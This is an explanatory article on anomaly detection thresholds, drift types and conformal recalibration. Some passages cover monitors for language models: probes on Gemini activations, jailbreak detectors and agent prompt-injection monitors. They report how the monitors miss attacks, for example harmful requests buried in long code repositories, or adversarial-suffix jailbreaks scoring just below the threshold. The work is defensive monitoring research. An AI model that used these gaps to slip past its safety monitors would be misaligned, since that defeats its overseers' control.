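# Covariate drift and concept drift in deployed anomaly detectors, and what recalibrating the threshold can repair

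## How an anomaly detector turns a score into an alarm

Anomaly detection is the automated search for rare cases that differ from ordinary data, such as an intruder in a computer network, a fraudulent card payment, a server about to fail, or a request that tries to get hacking help from a chatbot. A detector first gives each input a numerical score, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs. It then raises an alarm if the score reaches a cutoff, called the threshold.

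The threshold is a single number, so it is much easier to change than the score, which usually comes from a machine-learning model. Building a new model takes data, computing time and often expert labels. When data change after deployment, operators therefore have good reason to adjust the threshold first. Whether that is enough depends on what the score and the threshold each contribute.

### Two detectors taken apart

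*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) presents a network monitor of the same name, designed to run on cheap routers. For each packet, the monitor computes 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and over the same connection, such as packet sizes, packet rates and the delays between packets, across five time windows ranging from 100 milliseconds to a minute. It feeds these statistics to several small neural networks called autoencoders, each of which compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. After training on normal traffic, an autoencoder reconstructs normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, and the size of the mismatch is its reconstruction error. Kitsune passes these errors to a final autoencoder, whose reconstruction error is the score.

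The threshold is much simpler. During training, Kitsune records φ, the largest score it produces on normal traffic. The operator chooses a sensitivity factor β of at least 1, and after training any packet scoring above φ × β triggers an alert. Raising β reduces the number of alerts without changing the autoencoders' weights.

The same division appears in monitors for language models. On the way to an answer, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its hidden activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained small classifiers, known as probes, on the activations of Google's model Gemini to spot prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little cost. The simplest probe takes the activation vector x at each of the prompt's n tokens (words or pieces of words),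 multiplies it by a learned weight vector w, and averages:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

A standard function then maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the threshold τ, the operator can intervene instead of letting the model continue its answer. The work contributed to probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Learning from anomalies, or only from normal data

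Kramár and colleagues had benign prompts to train on, as well as attack prompts labelled by cybersecurity experts. Kitsune is trained without labelled attacks. Mirsky and colleagues avoid them because labelling is slow and expensive, normal traffic on one network may not be normal on another, and attackers keep inventing new attacks, so no training set could contain every class of malicious traffic.

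Security researchers call training on normal data alone "zero-positive" learning. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, divide it into two approaches. One is reconstruction, as in Kitsune. The other is prediction: the model learns which event normally comes next in a sequence, and an event to which it gave a low probability looks suspicious. (The raw output there runs the wrong way, since high means normal. Flipping its sign gives a score in the sense used here.)

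DeepLog (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) is a prediction detector for system logs. It reduces each log line to its message type and uses a short window of recent types to rank every possible next type by probability. Several next types can be normal. For example, after a machine tries to reach a host, it may log that it is waiting for a reply or that it has connected. DeepLog therefore accepts any message whose type is among the top g candidates and flags the rest. The score is the rank of the message that arrived, and g is the threshold.

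A detector that learned from normal data uses how unusual an event is as a stand-in for how harmful it is, so it gives high scores to rare but innocent events and low scores to attacks that resemble everyday activity. A detector that learned from labelled anomalies may be good only at detecting similar ones. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a language model's safety training. A simple probe trained on labelled prompts separated its training categories well in cross-validation but left large gaps on families of attack absent from the training data.

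### Error rates and the base rate

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or power, is the share of anomalies that raise one. Neither depends on how common anomalies are, which is convenient for testing and treacherous for planning, because the person who answers the alarms cares about a third number: precision, the share of alarms that are real. Precision does depend on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are anomalies. Bayes' theorem gives the relation, with b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate:

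precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

If 0.1% of a million events are anomalies, there are 1,000 anomalies and 999,000 normal events. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would produce 9,990 false alarms. If the detector caught every anomaly, about ten in every eleven alarms would still be false.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a harsher case. A small computer installation produces a million audit records a day, which Axelsson groups into 100,000 events, and has two intrusions. With a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, staff get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must fall to one in 100,000, even with perfect detection. At that false-positive rate, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers precision only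 from about 66% to 58%. Precision depends more on the false-positive rate because that rate applies to far more events than the detection rate does.

Studies of control rooms in power stations and mills suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. Axelsson relied on these studies after finding no experiments on security staff, so the evidence for security alarms is indirect, but designers of current systems act on a similar worry. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold τ by minimising a weighted sum of errors on held-out prompts. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50 and a missed attack a weight of 5. A false alarm on a benign question about cybersecurity has a weight of 2, because some caution is tolerable there.

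The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one input. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a language-model agent's monitor may have many chances to raise an alarm during one task. If each harmless step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a task with ten such steps has about a 40% chance of at least one. An operator who wants to limit interrupted tasks therefore needs the false-positive rate per task rather than per step.

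### A worked example, and the curve behind it

An idealised detector makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores of anomalies follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the base rate is 0.1%. A threshold of 2.326 cuts off the top 1% of normal scores. It lies 0.674 standard deviations below the anomalies' mean, so 75% of anomalies reach it. Other thresholds give other bargains:

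| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms per million events | True alarms per million events | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 91% | 49,950 | 912 | 1.8% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 75% | 9,990 | 750 | 7.0% |
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 46% | 999 | 464 | 32% |
| 3.719 | 0.01% | 24% | 100 | 236 | 70% |

Every row describes the same score. Plotting its detection rate against its false-positive rate for all possible thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In this example, the curve's equation is d = Φ(3 + Φ⁻¹(f)), where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Moving the threshold moves the detector along the curve, so it either raises fewer false alarms and misses more anomalies, or the reverse. Moving the threshold cannot take the detector to a point off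 the curve, such as 1% false positives with 95% detection.

Catching more anomalies without raising more false alarms requires a better score. If a new model raised the anomalies' mean score from 3 to 4 and changed nothing else, the same threshold of 2.326 would catch 95% of them. With a worse model that lowered the mean to 2, it would catch 37%. The curve depends only on the order in which the score ranks inputs. Doubling every score preserves that order, so the curve stays the same, and doubling the threshold as well keeps the detection and false alarm rates unchanged.

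The way a detector computes its score can greatly affect how many attacks it misses. Kramár and colleagues tested the Gemini probes on prompts that bury a harmful request in whole code repositories. The simple averaging probe missed 99% of these attacks, while a probe that takes the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%. Their false-positive rates on long benign prompts were 0.5% and 1.2% respectively, so the miss rates are not exactly comparable. The averaging probe misses more because one harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of tokens barely changes an average, but it can change a maximum a great deal.

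Such improvements have a limit. Neyman-Pearson classification is the task of catching as many anomalies as possible while holding the false-positive rate at or below a chosen limit. *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) gives the classical solution, which is to divide the probability density of an input among anomalies by its density among normal inputs and raise an alarm where the ratio is large enough. No other rule does better at the same false-positive rate. In the worked example, the ratio at score s is e^(3s − 4.5), which rises steadily with s, so no rule based on that score can do better than a plain threshold. At the threshold of 2.326 the ratio is about 12, but normal inputs outnumber anomalies 999 to 1, so among inputs scoring right at the threshold there are about 84 normal ones for every anomaly.

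Researchers often compress the whole curve into one number, the area under it, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½·P(S₁ = S₀)

Here S₁ is the anomaly's score and S₀ is the normal input's score. Ties are common when a score takes only a few values, as DeepLog's ranks do. AUROC is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. In the worked example, S₁ − S₀ has mean 3 and variance 2, so AUROC is Φ(3/√2), about 0.983.

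A detector can have an excellent AUROC even when 93% of its alarms are false at a 1% false-positive rate, because AUROC depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate. The ROC curve doesn't reflect the base rate either. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* with artificial data containing one anomaly per 100 normal inputs. The curve looks superb, with 99% detection at 1% false positives, but the operator gets 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. They also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part.

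AUROC also averages over the entire curve, including unacceptably high false-positive rates, and real scores do not always follow two bell curves. Gao tested a monitor meant to predict whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 positive cases. Tehabsim and colleagues report a similar gap for a detector called MTK, which tracks where a prompt's activations fall among benign and malicious reference prompts. On the model Llama-2, against one family of jailbreaks that use an adversarial suffix, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but detected only 11% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. Two bell curves of equal width with that AUROC would give about 73% detection at the same false-positive rate. The attack scores were clustered just below the threshold, and detection rose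 to 100% at a false-positive rate of 7.6%.

On Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues' adaptation of another detector, HiddenDetect, caught no attacks from the same family at the 5% setting. This failure differs from the previous one because the AUROC was 0.09. Nearly all of these attacks scored below typical harmless prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged most of the harmless traffic.

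## Covariate drift, concept drift and the cases between them

Each error rate above describes a fixed population of inputs. The population changes once a detector is in use, and the effect on the detector's alarms depends on which part has changed.

Suppose a company has 999 staff who each log in 100 times a month. Nine work at night and 990 by day, so there are 900 harmless night logins and 99,000 harmless day logins. Intruders add another 100 logins, 80 of them at night. A crude detector uses only whether a login comes by day or by night, and it raises an alarm for every night login. It flags 900 of the 99,900 harmless logins, a false-positive rate of 0.9%, and 80 of the 100 intrusions, a detection rate of 80%.

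### Two ways to factor one distribution

Let X stand for what the detector sees of an input, and let Y stand for the truth about it: 1 for an anomaly, 0 for a normal input. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. It splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) is the distribution of inputs. In the example, 980 of 100,000 logins (0.98%) come at night. P(Y = 1 | X = x) is the probability that an input x is an anomaly. It is 80/980, or 8.2%, for a night login and 20/99,020, or 0.02%, for a day login.

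Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the input variables (covariates), that leaves the anomaly probability of every input unchanged. Concept drift is a change in the anomaly probability of at least some inputs, whether or not P(X) changes too. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call concept drift "pure class drift" when P(X) stays the same.

Covariate drift requires the normal and anomalous cases of any given input to change in frequency by the same factor. For example, if night logins become ten times as common and their anomaly probability stays at 8.2%, harmless and hostile night logins must each have become ten times as common.

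The joint distribution also splits the other way round:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(Y = 1) is the base rate, and P(X | Y) describes what normal inputs and anomalies look like. In label shift, the base rate changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, as when ten times as many intruders attack in the same way as before. The false-positive rate and the detection rate stay the same, and only precision changes. In the earlier example with two bell curves and a threshold of 2.326, precision rises from 7% to 43% if the base rate goes from 0.1% to 1%, and drops to 0.7% if the base rate falls to 0.01%.

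Label shift can mislead an operator who watches only the number of alarms. When the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, that detector's alarms rise from 10,740 to 17,400 per million events. False alarms fall slightly, from 9,990 to 9,900, but an operator who sees only the total may think they have risen. Raising the threshold to bring the total back down would lose real detections.

Label shift also changes anomaly probabilities, which is less obvious. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, derives this from Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to see in odds:

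odds that x is an anomaly = b/(1 − b) · p₁(x)/p₀(x)

Here b is the base rate, p₁(x) is the density of x among anomalies and p₀(x) the density among normal inputs. Changing the base rate multiplies every input's odds of being an anomaly by the same factor. In the bell-curve example, an input that scores exactly 2.326 had a 1.2% chance of being an anomaly at the old base rate and has a 10.7% chance at the new one. Label shift is therefore a form of concept drift by the definition above.

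Label shift is a mild form of concept drift because it keeps inputs in the same order of anomaly probability. Scott puts label shift and covariate shift in a wider class in which the anomaly probabilities before and after the shift are strictly increasing functions of each other. Outside that class, concept drift can change this order, and a score that ranked inputs well may then rank them badly.

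### Where the names come from

Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Beyond Incremental Processing*, used "drift" for concepts that change over time. They asked how a learning program could tell whether a failed prediction was due to random noise or the start of a real change. Widmer and Kubat (1993), in *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking*, distinguished two kinds of drift. Real concept drift reflects a change in the world, such as a change in what people consider modern music. Virtual concept drift exists only in the computer's model of the world, for instance because the data lack a relevant feature.

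"Covariate shift" comes from statistics. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) had in mind surveys and designed experiments, where the people or settings observed differ from the population of interest. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela et al., 2009) then supplied "dataset shift" as an umbrella term for any difference between the joint distributions at training and at test. Researchers who compare a training set with a test set mostly say "shift", while those who follow a stream of data over time mostly say "drift". They use "drift" for sudden changes too, although the word suggests something slow, as *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) notes.

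Several of these terms have since acquired conflicting meanings. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, and Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, which makes covariate drift one kind of concept drift. Gama and colleagues also list rival meanings of "virtual drift", including a change that moves the boundary between classes and a change that leaves the target concept alone. *Learning from Data Streams* defines virtual drift as a change in P(X) while P(X | Y) stays constant. If P(X | Y) is constant, P(X) can change only through the base rate, so virtual drift in this sense is label shift, which counts as real drift under the more common definition.

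Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terminology in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They found that published definitions of covariate shift contradicted each other on whether P(y | x) may change. Their own scheme depends on the direction of cause and effect. Under it, covariate shift can occur only where the inputs cause the label, and label shift (which they call "prior probability shift") only where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The paper is inconsistent about prior probability shift, because its formal definition holds P(x | y) constant but its closing summary holds P(y | x) constant instead.

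Webb and colleagues doubt that the causal condition is useful, because in many real tasks some inputs influence the label, some result from it and others only share a cause with it. Anomaly detection offers some support for this doubt. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list card fraud as a case where the inputs cause the label, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. But one could as easily say that the label causes the inputs, because a thief with a stolen card makes unusual purchases.

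Research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those a classifier was trained on, uses the same terms in yet another way. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) start from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They treat corrupted versions of those pictures as covariate shift and pictures from other classes as concept shift. They take their formal definitions from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, but require only that P(X) stay roughly the same under concept shift. This kind of concept shift introduces new kinds of picture, which the detector has to find, without changing the label of any existing picture.

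| Change | Name | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs change; no anomaly probability does | Covariate drift | Covariate shift, virtual drift, sampling shift |
| Some anomaly probabilities change | Concept drift | Real drift, actual shift, class drift, concept shift |
| The base rate changes; normal inputs and anomalies each look the same as before | Label shift | Prior probability shift, target shift |
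| Anything in the joint distribution changes | Dataset shift | Concept drift, in the broad sense |

### Harmless users and a suspicious habit

Suppose 90 of the company's day workers move to the night shift. Harmless night logins rise from 900 to 9,900 a month, while intrusions at night stay at 80. The anomaly probability of a night login therefore falls from 8.2% (80 in 980) to 0.8% (80 in 9,980), which is concept drift by definition. Practitioners often call it covariate drift because the mix of inputs has visibly changed and nobody has redefined an intrusion.

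The odds formula shows that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. When harmless users take up a habit, p₀(x) rises for that habit, so the odds of an anomaly must fall if the base rate and the anomalies stay the same. A change in normal behaviour alone can therefore be covariate drift only if it is confined to inputs that anomalies never produce, because their anomaly probability is zero both before and after the change.

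Concept drift is easily mistaken for covariate drift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with two classes whose inputs form bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5. They move the second curve to 0.5, state that P(y | x) has not changed, and report that the best boundary between the classes has moved. These claims cannot all be true if all errors count equally, because the best boundary then lies where the two classes are equally probable and can move only if P(y | x) changes. If each curve still contains one class, and the classes are equally common, the boundary moves from 0 to −0.5. An input at −0.25 probably belonged to the first class before the move and probably belongs to the second after it, so the example shows concept drift.

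Suppose instead that night logins had risen to the same total of 9,980 through covariate drift alone. Their anomaly probability would still be 8.2%, so about 815 of them would be intrusions rather than 80. A log that records only login times would look the same in both cases. Label shift could also produce that log, if about 11,500 of 100,000 logins were intrusions. More generally, many joint distributions of inputs and labels fit the same distribution of inputs (Tasche, 2023). An analyst with no new labels therefore has to make an assumption, usually either covariate shift or label shift, and often chooses between them on causal grounds.

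The classification also depends on the detector's inputs. Suppose they include the staff rota as well as the time, and intruders pick accounts at random. Both before and after the 90 people change shifts, a night login on a night worker's account has an anomaly probability of about 0.08%, and a night login on a day worker's account is always an intrusion. Only the proportions of these combinations change. The same reorganisation is therefore concept drift for a detector without the rota and covariate drift for a detector with it. Widmer and Kubat had such missing features in mind when they wrote of virtual drift, although the modern definition of "virtual" excludes the case without the rota.

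### Attackers, rules and broken data

An attacker who copies normal behaviour changes p₁(x) instead of p₀(x). If 60 of the 80 night-time intruders switch to office hours, the anomaly probability of a night login falls to 2.2% and that of a day login rises from 0.02% to 0.08%, so this too is concept drift. The false-positive rate stays the same, but detection drops from 80% to 20%. Night logins are still more suspicious than day logins, but the order would have reversed if all 80 intruders had switched. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that an adversary can introduce any kind of dataset shift, and they give intrusion detection as one example.

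A policy change is the clearest case of concept drift. Webb and colleagues give the example of a change in tax law, which changes which taxpayers are compliant. Suppose the company forbids logins from personal laptops, and the security team now wants alarms for these as well as for intrusions. Staff make 500 such logins a month during the day. Until they change their habits, P(X) does not change. The anomaly probability of a day login rises from 0.02% to 0.5%, and the detection rate falls to 13%, although every login gets the same score as before.

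Drift caused by faulty data is harder to classify. Suppose a join, the database operation that matches records from two tables, fails and the software sets the hour of every login to zero. The detector then treats every login as a midnight login and raises an alarm for each one. Staff and intruders behave as before, but the probability that a recorded night login is anomalous is now the base rate, 0.1%. The recorded data therefore show concept drift, together with a large change in P(X). Widmer and Kubat would have called this drift virtual, since it happens only in the computer. The failure would amount to covariate drift if the lost feature carried no information about anomalies beyond what the remaining features provide.

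| What happens | Anomaly probability of a night login | Anomaly probability of a day login | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 8.2% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 80% |
| Covariate drift towards night logins | 8.2% | 0.02% | 9.2% | 98% |
| 90 staff move to the night shift | 0.8% | 0.02% | 9.9% | 80% |
| 60 intruders move to office hours | 2.2% | 0.08% | 0.9% | 20% |
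| Ten times as many intrusions (label shift) | 47% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 80% |
| Ban on personal laptops | 8.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 13% |
| Broken join sets every hour to zero | 0.1% | none recorded | 100% | 100% |

Every row except the first two shows concept drift. The false-positive rate rises elevenfold in one of these cases and stays the same in three, so the type of drift is a poor predictor of its effect on alarms.

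The definitions don't apply to inputs that never occurred before. If the company introduces a phone app, logins from it have no earlier anomaly probability to compare with the present one. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) separates "zoom-in" virtual drift, towards inputs that were rare but present, from "expansionary" virtual drift, into a region with no earlier data. Classing the second kind as virtual is a convention, and for an anomaly detector it amounts to a guess about how suspicious the new inputs would have been if they had occurred earlier.

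### Detectors that have seen only normal data

All of this assumes that somebody outside the detector decides what an anomaly is. A detector trained only on normal data has no such labels, and its users can easily start treating "anomalous" as "unlike the training data". Every drift is then covariate drift, because the training data are fixed: an input unlike them today will be unlike them next year, so its probability of being an anomaly can never change. If "anomalous" means "unlike current data", a change in P(X) can itself change which inputs are anomalies. Webb and colleagues accept a version of this for learning without labels, where they treat the concept as the distribution of the data and any change in it as concept drift. Distinguishing the two kinds of drift therefore requires a definition of an anomaly that does not refer to the data, such as "a login by someone who does not own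 the account".

Han and colleagues faced this problem when they built OWAD, a system that detects changes in normal data and adapts a detector to them. They divide the space of possible inputs into an abnormal part and a normal part, X_N, and define normality shift as a change in

P(x ∈ X_N, y) = P(x) · P(y | x ∈ X_N)

Under one classification, a change in P(x) is "virtual" and a change in P(y | x) is "actual". This classification assumes that an input's features determine whether it is normal, so every possible input belongs to either a normal part or an anomalous part. That excludes cases such as a night login that could be either. It also makes a change in P(y | x) hard to interpret, because every input in the normal part is normal. The most natural reading is that actual shift moves the border between the two parts.

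When the intruders moved to office hours, the detector lost three-quarters of its detections even though harmless logins did not change. This is a counterexample to Han and colleagues' conclusion that a system which handles changes in normal data has, in theory, also handled changes in anomalies. They reach that conclusion by treating abnormality as the exact opposite of normality.

They also write that a virtual shift "does not decrease model performance", and on that ground concentrate on actual shift. Something close to this is true. Covariate drift leaves every anomaly probability alone, so if each kind of error has a fixed cost, the inputs that deserved an alarm before the drift still deserve one after it. Lu and colleagues make this narrower claim when they write that a drift in P(X) does not affect the decision boundary. But the best possible rule can still make more mistakes when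 difficult inputs become more common. Write η(x) for the anomaly probability of x. The false-positive rate is then

f = (sum of P(x)·(1 − η(x)) over inputs that raise an alarm) / (sum of P(x)·(1 − η(x)) over all inputs)

P(x) appears in every term. In the login example, covariate drift alone raises f from 0.9% to 9.2%. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that virtual drift can change a model's error.

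Covariate drift can also increase a detector's errors if its model is too simple to express the true relation. Such a model fits the inputs that were most common in training better than it fits others, so its errors increase when drift makes those other inputs more common. Shimodaira proved that, with enough data, ordinary fitting is the best choice if the model can express the true relation. Otherwise, training examples need weights that reflect how common such inputs are in the population of interest.

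Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) investigated this question experimentally in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*. They split data streams into batches and trained a model on each batch to learn the relation between its inputs and labels. Labelling one batch's inputs with another batch's model let them change P(X) and P(Y | X) separately. They then trained five kinds of classifier on 400 examples each and tested them on fresh examples with no drift, real drift and virtual drift, repeating this 500 times per stream.

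Both real and virtual drift made a drop in performance more likely for all five classifiers. On artificial streams, real drift did more damage. On streams built from real-world data, which included card payments and web traffic, virtual drift tended to be slightly more harmful for every classifier except a linear support vector machine, even though the researchers had strengthened the real drift by flipping labels. This ranking may not carry over to other data, since it depends on how much of each drift the streams contain. The classifiers were also trained with labels, unlike the detectors that OWAD serves. Still, the experiment found many clear drops under virtual drift, and one is enough to refute a general claim that there are none.

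OWAD does not depend on that statement. Han and colleagues concede that they cannot observe the actual shift directly, so the system compares the detector's outputs on old normal inputs with its outputs on new ones. Those outputs can change under either covariate drift or concept drift. False alarms come from the scores of normal inputs, so the comparison is directly relevant to them under both kinds of drift. It includes no anomalies, so it cannot reveal a fall in the detection rate.

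## How a threshold is recalibrated and what data it needs

False alarms come only from normal inputs, so an operator can set a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate without a single example of an anomaly. For a target rate α, such as 1%, the procedure is:

1. Collect m normal inputs that represent current conditions and played no part in training the detector. These form the reference set.
2. Score each of them with the detector in its current state.
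3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Set the threshold just above the r-th highest score, where r is α(m + 1) rounded down.

With 1,000 reference inputs and a 1% target, r is 10. The new threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the normal scores, the value that a share α of them exceeds. Training inputs are unsuitable because a model usually fits them better than it fits new data, so their scores, and any threshold based on them, tend to be too low.

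The procedure works because of what the false-positive rate is:

false-positive rate at threshold t = P(S ≥ t | Y = 0)

S is the score of a current input. The formula uses neither the anomalies' scores nor the old data. If the reference set is a fair sample of current normal inputs, the share of its scores at or above t estimates the false-positive rate, whatever has changed since the last calibration. Suppose drift moves the mean of the normal scores in the bell-curve example from 0 to 1. The old threshold of 2.326 now flags 9.2% of normal inputs instead of 1%. Recalibrating on a fresh reference set raises the threshold to about 3.326 and returns the rate to about 1%, whether the cause was covariate drift, concept drift or a new sensor. It does not guarantee that the detector still catches enough anomalies at the new threshold.

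The type of drift therefore affects the false-positive rate after recalibration only through the reference set. Some methods of collecting a reference set yield current normal inputs after any drift, while others do so only after covariate drift.

The score must also have enough distinct values to make the target false-alarm rate achievable. When 90 of the company's staff moved to the night shift, night logins rose to 9.9% of harmless logins. The crude day-or-night detector gives all night logins the same score, so it can flag all of them or none, and no threshold yields a false-alarm rate of 1%. With a 1% target, the procedure above would raise no alarms.

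### How many normal inputs a target needs

A reference set is a sample, so the threshold will usually be somewhat off. One guarantee limits the average false-positive rate over many possible reference sets. It comes from conformal inference, a family of methods that give error guarantees without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of scores. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain it through a p-value for each new input with score s:

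p = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ s) / (m + 1)

Raising an alarm when p ≤ α is the same as following step 4. If the new input is normal and comes from the same source as the reference inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the joint ranking, so its chance of landing in the top r is r/(m + 1), which is at most α. The added 1s count the new input itself. This argument holds even for a poor model, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the reference inputs and the new input is equally likely.

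A recalibrated threshold can meet its target false-positive rate on average and still exceed it with a particular reference set. With 99 reference inputs and a 1% target, the threshold lies just above the highest score. The false-positive rate averages 1% over many such sets, but an operator has only one, with a 37% chance of a rate above 1% and about a 5% chance of a rate above 3%.

A stricter guarantee limits the false-positive rate for 95% of reference sets. For each normal input, let u be the share of all current normal inputs that score above it. If scores never tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The false-positive rate of a threshold at the r-th highest reference score is then the r-th smallest of m independent random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta distribution:

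false-positive rate ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1)

Its mean is r/(m + 1), as before. For 95% confidence, the operator picks the largest r for which at least 95% of this distribution lies at or below α. If only inputs that score strictly above the chosen reference score raise an alarm, ties can only lower the false-positive rate.

If m is too small, even r = 1 fails. The highest reference score is too low a threshold when every reference input has u above α, which happens with probability (1 − α)^m. Keeping that probability to 5% or less requires m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α). Deng (2026) calculates the minimums for 95% confidence in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*. The minimums for the average guarantee follow from 1/(m + 1) ≤ α.

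| Target false-positive rate | Normal units needed for the average guarantee | Normal units needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These minimums give a valid threshold but reduce detection. With 299 units and a 1% target, r must be 1, so the false-positive rate averages only 0.33%. In the original bell-curve example, a rate of 0.33% instead of 1% lowers detection from 75% to 61%. More data reduces this loss by bringing the average rate closer to the target. For a 10% target at 95% confidence, 69 units allow r = 3 and an average rate of 4.3%, while 372 units allow r = 28 and an average of 7.5%.

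Deng tested the 95% rule on industrial inspection images, with 150 normal images in each reference set and a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The rule picks the ninth-highest score, for which the Beta distribution predicts an average rate of 6.0%. Across three detectors and three kinds of imaging, the average rates on separate normal images ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, one of six thresholds gave a rate of 12.3%. The guarantee allows for an occasional rate above the target, but it does not cover drift after calibration or images that depend on each other, such as several from one production batch.

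### Events, sessions and tasks

Both guarantees apply to whatever unit the operator samples. The earlier example, in which a 5% rate per step became about 40% per ten-step task, assumed independent steps, but events within a task are seldom independent. Gao shows that if each of a task's n events has a false-alarm rate of p, the rate per task can be anywhere from p, if the false alarms always coincide, to n·p (capped at 100%), if they never do. To control the rate per task, the operator can give each task the highest score among its events and use whole tasks as the reference units.

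Sampling frequency matters in the same way. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With a reading every ten seconds, that rate produces about one false alarm every three hours.

Choosing a larger unit shrinks the reference set. In one of Gao's four tests, a language-model agent operated customer-management software through a web browser. The monitor scored 2,237 moments in the test data alone, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent normal task templates. That is below the minimum of 29 for a 10% target, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao does not count this as a false-positive rate of zero.

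Gao's test with malicious instructions planted in a tool's output had enough data, but the monitor still raised too many false alarms. Each data point was a case that the agent attempted ten times. With 100 normal calibration cases and a 10% target, the chosen threshold should have had a false-positive rate of at most 8.9%, at 95% confidence. On the test cases, the three main versions of the monitor had rates of 18.7% to 20.0%, or 14 to 15 false alarms in 75 cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. More likely, the reference cases did not represent the test cases, which involved different user tasks.

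A detector's false-positive rate can be correct overall but vary between types of cases. At the 5% setting, one version raised two false alarms, both in cases that involved the messaging tool Slack. Its false-positive rate was 14% in those cases and 2.7% overall, although two alarms are too few to estimate the difference well.

### Where the reference inputs come from

| Source | Gives the target rate when | Main weakness |
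|---|---|---|
| Stored normal inputs, scored again | Normal inputs have not changed, though the detector may have | Cannot reflect new normal behaviour |
| Freshly verified normal inputs | They are a random sample of current normal inputs | Takes expert labour |
| Unscreened live traffic | Anomalies in it are very rare | Anomalies usually push the threshold up |
| Old normal inputs, reweighted | Anomaly probabilities have not changed and the weights are accurate | Fails after some kinds of concept drift |

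Stored inputs are useful when the scores have changed but the inputs have not. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied activation probes that flag harmful prompts. They updated the language model but kept the same probe and threshold. In the worst case, moving from base Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. They then used the updated model to score 1,000 stored benign prompts and set a new threshold from those scores. Across nine combinations of model update and dataset, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Fresh benign prompts did about as well, at 0.96 to 1.02 times the target.

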